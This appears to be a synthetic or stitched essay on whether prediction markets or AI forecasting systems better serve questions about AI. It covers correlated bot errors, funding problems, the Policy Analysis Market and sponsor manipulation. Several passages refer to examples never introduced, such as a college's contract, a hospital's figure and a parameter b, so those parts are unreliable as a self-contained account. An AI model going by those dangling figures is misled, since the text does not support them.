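The clearest advantage of a market over an AI forecaster is access to private information. If Company X has published no release date for its model Y, an AI system won't find one by searching, but a market can pay someone who has heard about the company's plans. The legal and ethical objections to paying X's own employees still apply, but suppliers, customers and rivals may each legitimately know a little.

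A market also produces one number that everyone can see. Suppose two legislators ask different AI systems whether a licensing law would prevent a disaster, and one gets 5% and the other 25%. Each can suspect the other's system of bias, especially if the law would regulate the company that made it. Astral Codex Ten argues that a market can settle such disagreements, because the systems can bet against each other and anyone can see which ones win. Schwarz partly agrees, and thinks prices that appear in the news could influence institutions more than private conversations with a chatbot, since institutions often act on common knowledge.

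Markets also penalize error, since a bad trader loses money and has less to bet with next time, while a chatbot's developer may lose nothing when a forecast is wrong. This is a weaker argument for markets, because Metaculus keeps public scores and pays prizes without any trading. Alexander has suggested play-money markets for bots, which would rank them in much the same way without anyone risking real money.

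AI forecasters have an advantage over conditional markets in comparing policies. Decision selection bias can make a conditional market misleading, but someone using an AI system can ask what effect the licensing law itself would have. FutureSearch added this feature after seeing a draft of Alexander's post. But nobody can score the answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

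### Asking AI about AI

Superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress, so matching their accuracy is less of a reason to trust an AI system's forecasts about AI than its forecasts on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says in a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that the institute is now trying to identify whose forecasts about AI deserve trust.

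AI systems could easily repeat the mistake. They learn from text that people wrote when models were weaker, and Metaculus uses a standard prompt to remind its bots that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible for most laws and wars, but if a benchmark's scores have doubled in a year, it could make a bot's forecast too low unless the bot treats the trend as the status quo.

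Alexander asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems how likely the United States and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave a probability of 1%, and Preseen's gave 2.2%. Alexander works with people trying to bring about such a treaty, and he decided not to give up because he thought the question was too unlike those on which the systems had proved accurate. He admits that this looks bad, because he expects other people to be too stubborn to trust AI forecasts. But his reason is a good one, since a record of forecasting elections and interest rates is limited evidence of how well a system can forecast an unprecedented treaty.

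The two systems' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems. If n forecasts each have a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If ten forecasts each had a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors were uncorrelated, averaging them would cut the error to about 3 points. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still have an error of about 9 points, and averaging a thousand forecasts would hardly reduce it further.

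Bots that use the same model are likely to make similar mistakes. When Metaculus surveyed bot makers after the spring tournament, the ten best-placed outside teams that replied had all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, and nine had used GPT-5.4. Adding more bots can also mean adding worse ones. Wilson reports that in the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the best ten.

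A market full of such bots could have heavy trading but reflect little more than one model's forecast. If that model underestimates AI progress, the price will be too low, and more bots will make it harder to correct. But traders could profit from correcting the error, whereas a person who correctly disagrees with a chatbot earns nothing. For example, someone who knew that a benchmark score was about to jump could buy from all the bots at the low price.

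## Who uses the forecasts and who would pay for them

Traders will correct a wrong price only if the market holds enough money to reward them, and few people have put money into markets on important questions about AI. Exchanges have little reason to do so, because they earn from trading and therefore list what people like to bet on. Until April 2025, Kalshi's fee peaked at 1.75 cents for a contract priced at 50 cents. At that rate, a football match with 100 million contracts traded brings in $1.75 million, while a question with 8,000 brings in $140, which wouldn't cover a lawyer's fee for the afternoon spent writing the rules.

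Kalshi's weekly Covid markets averaged only $8,000 in trading and had no institutional users. Schwarz writes in Asterisk that these markets were exactly what experts had been asking for, and a hospital could have used them to plan staffing. Markets on climate and natural disasters also failed to attract either traders or the agencies that respond to disasters. There was too little trading to make the prices credible, and with no users, nobody had a reason to pay for more.

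Some early supporters of prediction markets are dismayed. The economist Justin Wolfers, who helped make the academic case for easing restrictions on them, estimates in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They’ve Become* (Platypus Economics, 2026) that roughly 90% of the money on Kalshi and Polymarket is bet on sports. He calls the result a "backdoor sportsbook". The 90% figure fits Kalshi better than Polymarket, where Astral Codex Ten put sports' share at 37% in January.

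### Why each user waits for another to pay

Anyone who wants a forecast can read a public market price for free. This creates a free-rider problem, in which people who benefit whether or not they pay tend to leave the paying to others.

Each of the 1,000 hospitals with $100,000 at risk would gain $5,000 from a market that costs $10,833 on average, so none will buy it alone. Three of them could split the cost at $3,611 each and gain more than they pay. But each of the three would do better to let others pay, because the 997 hospitals that pay nothing see the same market price.

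A sponsor could collect pledges from the hospitals and charge them only if the pledges cover the whole cost. No hospital would then risk paying toward a market that never opens, but each could still hope that the others would pledge enough without its help. A hospital association could solve the problem by adding $11 to every member's annual fee. Many people who would benefit from AI forecasts, such as students choosing a career, have no association that could do this.

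### The Policy Analysis Market

A government can use taxes to pay for something that benefits everyone a little. The United States tried this with the Policy Analysis Market, a project of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. Hanson, one of the market's designers, describes it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*.

Traders were to forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth and American involvement in eight Middle Eastern countries, quarter by quarter. They could also have traded on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability in neighbouring countries. The budget included only $50,000 to subsidize trading, so the designers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. They had hoped to cover the whole world, but the Economist Intelligence Unit would have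 charged too much to judge afterwards how unstable each country had been.

The project had a funder but no committed user. Its designers considered running the markets inside government agencies, but chose a public market because the law made it hard for agencies to pay each other based on the outcome of a bet, and because no agency was strongly interested in collaborating.

On 28 July 2003 two senators complained that the Pentagon was planning to let people bet on individual terrorist attacks. The secretary of defense cancelled the programme the next morning, about a month before 100 testers were due to start trading with $100 each. Hanson calls the accusation false and writes that nobody from Congress asked the team about it before the cancellation.

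The misunderstanding was easy to make, though, because the project's website had a sample screen that included the assassination of Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack. DARPA's *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003) also described the wider programme's aim as using markets to "predict and thereby prevent terrorist attacks". The topic may not have been the only threat to the project. The Senate had already voted to cut off the office that ran it, because of privacy objections to a different project.

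### The proposal for markets on AI's economic effects

Empiricrafting proposed in 2026 that AI labs, large technology companies and donors sponsor markets on AI's effects. It gives several reasons these markets don't exist yet. Companies haven't shown much interest in hedging against AI's effects on employment, and traders want compensation for tying up money in long contracts. People also avoid markets where few others trade, so a new market may never get started. A sponsor could pay people to post offers until the market had enough trading to continue on its own.

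The intended users include students, employers and governments. Retraining a bookkeeper takes years, so a government needs to know which occupations will still exist when the training ends. Longer unemployment benefits make sense for workers who will find similar jobs after a delay, but are less useful if their occupation is disappearing. Empiricrafting argues that surveys can't fully meet this need. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute paid economists to forecast AI's effects, but the economists had almost nothing to lose by being wrong.

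The post leaves open how large the subsidies would have to be. Two economists, Andrey Fradkin of Boston University and Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, have asked for $250,000 on Manifund, a site where donors get their pledges back if a project misses its minimum. Over four months they would draft contracts on employment, AI capabilities and the adoption of AI, with backup data sources and rules for revisions. They would also talk to exchanges and market makers, get legal advice, and estimate the subsidies needed.

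None of the $250,000 would subsidize trading. If the pilot went well, Fradkin and Karger would seek money for the full project, which they expect to cost about $10 million. They had raised nothing by August 2026.

The two economists say the project could fail because sponsors give too little, regulators forbid the markets, or traders stay away despite the subsidies. The most expensive failure would be if traders came but forecast no better than existing methods, because the sponsors would find this out only after spending most of the money. The hospital's forecasts were worth 5% of the possible loss. If these forecasts were as useful, $10 million would pay for itself once they informed decisions with $200 million at stake. A national retraining programme could easily be that large.

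Donors have become harder to persuade. Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. It still makes what it considers key forecasting grants through other funds, including one for AI. Its *Request for Proposals* had offered $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, but the funder later warned applicants that it would support fewer projects than planned.

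A commercial version may not need donors. At the end of August, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* announced a partnership between PYMNTS, a business news and research company, and the exchange Crypto.com. The two companies planned to open more than 20 contracts in September on AI's effects and add about 25 each quarter. PYMNTS would settle them all with its own data, including a monthly survey of 4,000 American consumers.

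As the company argues, no trader can change what 4,000 people did last month, but PYMNTS writes the questions, and its staff could see the answers before traders do. Chance also matters when a result is close to a threshold. If 39.5% of consumers really use AI for some purpose, a random sample of 4,000 will put the figure above 40% about a quarter of the time. A firm that can wait a month can read the survey instead, so the forecasts are worth most if they look much further ahead.

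### When a lab pays for forecasts about itself

Empiricrafting calls AI labs natural sponsors because they have the money and a strong reason to want the information. Labs also have an interest in what other people believe. For example, a lab might want investors to think its model will replace most call-centre workers, and legislators to think it won't.

X could mislead people without manipulating a price. The college's contract on call-centre jobs falling by at least 5% traded at 45 cents, while its contract on a fall of at least 20% traded at 8 cents. X could sponsor only the 20% contract and advertise that traders see just an 8% chance of heavy job losses, while a trade union could sponsor only the 5% contract and advertise a 45% chance. Both prices could be accurate. Traders could profit by correcting a price that X had manipulated, but nobody can profit by pointing out that X chose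 a convenient threshold.

*Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a 2026 essay by the head of a group that forecasts catastrophic risks, warns that a sponsor can turn forecasting into propaganda by asking leading questions and choosing sympathetic forecasters. The risk is greater if the forecasters have nothing at stake. An open market at least prevents the sponsor from choosing who forecasts.

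A lab could also stop paying when it dislikes the forecast. Suppose X renews its subsidy every month, and the price of a contract on a serious accident involving Y starts to rise. If X stops paying, market makers may withdraw their offers, and the public loses a reliable price when it needs one. Sponsors should therefore pay the whole subsidy in advance, without the right to take it back.

A commenter on Empiricrafting worries instead that a few big sponsors with similar views would produce a confident price that reflects only their agreement with each other. This could happen if the sponsors did most of the trading themselves. If the subsidy is open to everyone, people who disagree with the sponsors have a reason to bet against them. Sponsors who think alike are more likely to do harm by all overlooking the same question when choosing what to fund.

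Fradkin and Karger may bar employees of leading AI companies from trading. A market on call-centre jobs would lose little information as a result, since a lab's staff have no special knowledge of national employment. A market on AI capabilities would lose the people who know most. The ban also wouldn't affect how questions are chosen. Several labs and some of their critics could address that by paying into one fund and letting an independent board choose the questions and thresholds.

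### The case that nobody acts on forecasts

This money would be wasted if nobody used the prices. Schwarz concludes in Asterisk that markets for interpreting the news, planning around policy and checking leaders' claims are often accurate, but he finds no evidence that anyone follows them, or should. Two-thirds of the money in markets on leaders' claims went to speculation about the Jeffrey Epstein files. In the policy markets, people traded $238 million on whether Judy Shelton would be nominated to chair the Federal Reserve. He does see value in 196 tariff markets, which many businesses could act on.

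Schwarz's best evidence is about Metaculus, where he used to work. It has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, with what he calls "minimal institutional impact". If institutions wanted only accuracy, some should have started using these forecasts by now. Schwarz concludes that the world has enough forecasts but too few ways to get them to people who could use them.

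He makes an exception for markets that track risks such as wars. Energy traders and shipping companies could use the prices during the 2026 war with Iran, and major newspapers reported them. But a story has to be big before it attracts enough traders, so he thinks these markets are good for following known risks but not for detecting new ones. A market on AI accidents might likewise attract enough traders only after the first accident made the news.

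Scott Alexander had predicted on his blog that large prediction markets would revolutionise society. In January 2026 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten, "I don't feel revolutionized", and suggested some possible reasons. News organisations may not have realised yet how useful the markets are. Articles about protests in Iran, for example, didn't mention that market prices implied a 20% chance of the country's leader losing power that month. Or perhaps an official would act much the same whether the chance of an event was 20% or 40%. Alexander also allowed that markets may have made public debate a little more sensible without anybody noticing.

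Alexander's remaining explanation is that the exchanges ask the wrong questions. He would like to know whether AI will be misaligned, whether building larger models will lead to AGI, and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. These questions are hard to turn into contracts because they are vague, distant or conditional on a policy. He thinks solutions exist but that exchanges have no reason to pursue them while sports betting is so profitable.

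*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is the harshest critique. Its author, once the top-ranked trader on Manifold, estimates that donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to give money where it will do the most good, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The same movement can point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 malaria deaths prevented. The author finds no comparable list of decisions that forecasting has improved, and suggests that donors keep paying because forecasting is part of their culture and because moving a market from 57% to 53% is fun and feels productive.

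The post also argues that if forecasts were so useful, donors would be hiring forecasters or subsidizing markets on important questions, but most of the money has gone to platforms, tools and research. The $100 million is therefore a poor test of whether a well-funded market can improve a particular decision, since hardly anyone has tried it. The sum is also small compared with what is at stake in the largest decisions about AI. At the hospital's rate of 5%, it would pay for itself by informing one decision with $2 billion at stake, but the post complains that nobody can identify such a decision.

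A grantmaker at the charity Founders Pledge, replying to the post, partly agrees. The grantmaker knows of no important institution that would respond differently to a 63% forecast and a 65% one. While investigating a grant to a security think tank, the grantmaker found that nearly everyone saw the forecasts as almost a side effect and expected to benefit more from writing precise questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking an argument into steps. If that is the main benefit, a market is a poor way to get it, because traders have no reason to explain their thinking and often have a good reason to keep it private.

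### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

The institute's chief executive answered at length in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop*, accepting that forecasting has fallen far short of what its supporters hoped for. The reply says that much of the institute's influence is confidential, so outsiders can check only some of its examples:

| Claimed use | What outsiders can check |
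|---|---|
| Helped inspire Open Philanthropy to fund better AI benchmarks | The funder's public call cites the institute's tournament |
| Informed major reports, such as the International AI Safety Report | The citations, but not whether they changed a decision |
| Briefed the Congressional Budget Office and British officials | The names of the agencies, but little about the results |
| Informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models | No details |
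| Advised senior American national security officials | No details |

The call for benchmarks is the best public example. Participants in the institute's 2022 tournament expected AI to master most existing benchmarks within a few years, and progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why they disagreed about AI's effects. The chief executive was told that these results influenced the funder's decision. Although the participants underestimated how fast AI would progress, their forecasts could still help because they were right that the world would soon need harder tests.

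The confidential examples may well be true, since AI companies and security agencies don't usually publish the advice they receive. But a donor can't tell whether the advice changed a decision. The Swift Centre, a forecasting group that says it has worked with AI labs and is advising a British minister's team, can't give details either. It does say most of its income comes from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. Paying clients are better evidence of usefulness than grants, though clients may not follow the advice they pay for.

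Even if the claims are all true, they make a stronger case for paying experts and skilled forecasters than for markets. The chief executive argues that markets are bad at estimating the effects of policies, offer poor incentives for forecasting distant or unlikely events, and leave out the experts whom officials want to cite.

### Decisions about AI that a price has changed

Neither Schwarz nor the institute's chief executive gives an example of a government or company changing a decision about AI because of a market price. In the clearest case, which is much smaller, Geodesic used play-money prices to choose AI safety projects. The prices mattered because Geodesic had promised in advance to follow them.

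Other examples are less direct. The article that urged investors not to ignore the 40% price on an Anthropic pause didn't name anyone who had sold shares because of it. The institute's chief executive points out that 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser, considers forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, but these don't come mainly from markets. Schwarz cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about Covid from Metaculus, and so avoided getting stranded abroad.

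Small decisions like his usually leave no record. A start-up that looked at Polymarket and delayed signing a lease would have no reason to announce it, so we can't infer much about small users from the lack of examples. We can infer more about governments, which publish reasons for many of their decisions and have rarely cited a market price.

AI safety funders may be the first regular users. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that politicians are hard to persuade, but many people in AI safety already take forecasts seriously. Good AI forecasters could therefore influence grants quickly. Their record on AI, however, is a reason for caution. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, which Alexander counts among their failures. A grantmaker who relied on that forecast would have planned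 for slower progress.

### Naming the user first

A sponsor can avoid paying for an unused forecast by finding someone who will use it before opening the market. Coefficient Giving gave credit to applicants who could show that decision-makers wanted their work. It also asked for forecasts that guide action, and noted that a rise in a candidate's chances from 45% to 60% has no clear implications for most people.

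The sponsor could also ask the user to write down what they would do at each price. The college might write that it will start its course if the contract on a 10% fall in call-centre jobs is trading below 30 cents on 1 March, and drop the plan otherwise. If a user writes the same action next to every plausible price, the sponsor can save its money. If the actions differ, the sponsor can later use the note to check whether the price changed the decision, which critics of forecasting have been asking to see. The college could leave the note with a lawyer until March so that manipulators don't know which price to aim for.

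Forecasts could trigger some decisions automatically. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggests that donors promise, for example, $100 million to be spent after an AI-enabled cyberattack causes more than $1 billion in damage. They would release the money early if a trusted forecast put the chance of such an attack at or above a set level, such as 5%. Donors who doubt the threat could still make this promise, because they would expect to pay only if they turned out to be wrong.

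An organisation that hoped to receive the $100 million would have a reason to push the price up. Suppose the true chance is 2% and the sponsor has set b at $1 million, a hundred times the hospital's figure. b determines the market's liquidity. Pushing the price from 2 to 5 cents would cost the organisation only about $12,000 on average if nobody pushed it back. Donors would be safer if they released a small first instalment and required the price to stay high for several weeks before they paid the rest.

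According to the same essay, putting $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 AI questions on Polymarket would probably improve public debate, but it probably wouldn't be the most efficient way to spend $100 million.

### Private markets and government buyers

An organisation that runs a market for its own staff gets most of the benefit, so it doesn't need to wait for others to pay. It can also let employees trade on confidential information without breaking a promise to their employer. Nelson, a researcher on DARPA's project, told Nextgov (*Is there a future for futures trading?*, 2004) that his group had wanted a market on terrorist attacks with traders from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence. He thought this market would have avoided the public outcry because nobody else would have known about it.

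Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all tried internal markets, but Asterisk describes the trials as small. Small groups can make too few trades. When the designers of the Policy Analysis Market had a dozen students trade for real money over a few days, they made only about a dozen trades. In later experiments, groups of six had to set 255 prices in five minutes, and an automated market maker gave more accurate results than the other methods. A few informed people may therefore be enough if they can trade with a program instead of waiting for one another.

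An AI company could use an internal prediction market to ask its staff whether a model will pass a safety test by March. Managers might learn about a problem that nobody had wanted to raise in a meeting. But employees may hesitate to bet against a project their boss likes, and managers could ignore the price, which regulators and customers wouldn't see.

A government has more reason to pay for forecasts that many people need. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes that the office of the US director of national intelligence use crowd forecasting more. It quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who says that forecasting the results of strategies one percentage point more accurately would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan cost trillions. If a better forecast made a government one percentage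 point less likely to start a $3 trillion war it would regret, the forecast would save $30 billion on average. But a more accurate forecast can only save this money if the government is willing to change its mind.

Officials may also prefer to buy forecasts from people they can name. *How AI will save prediction markets* asks why a sponsor should subsidize a market when it could pay the informed traders directly, and notes that about 3% of Polymarket's accounts took more than 30% of the gains. Direct payment is probably cheaper, but a government often doesn't know whom to hire for questions about AI.

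The US Department of Labor would be a sensible buyer of forecasts from the contract on call-centre jobs. It funds job training, and it could publish the prices so that colleges and students could use them. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whose figure settles the contract, is part of the department. The department would have to bar the bureau's staff from trading and let someone outside the department decide who gets paid.
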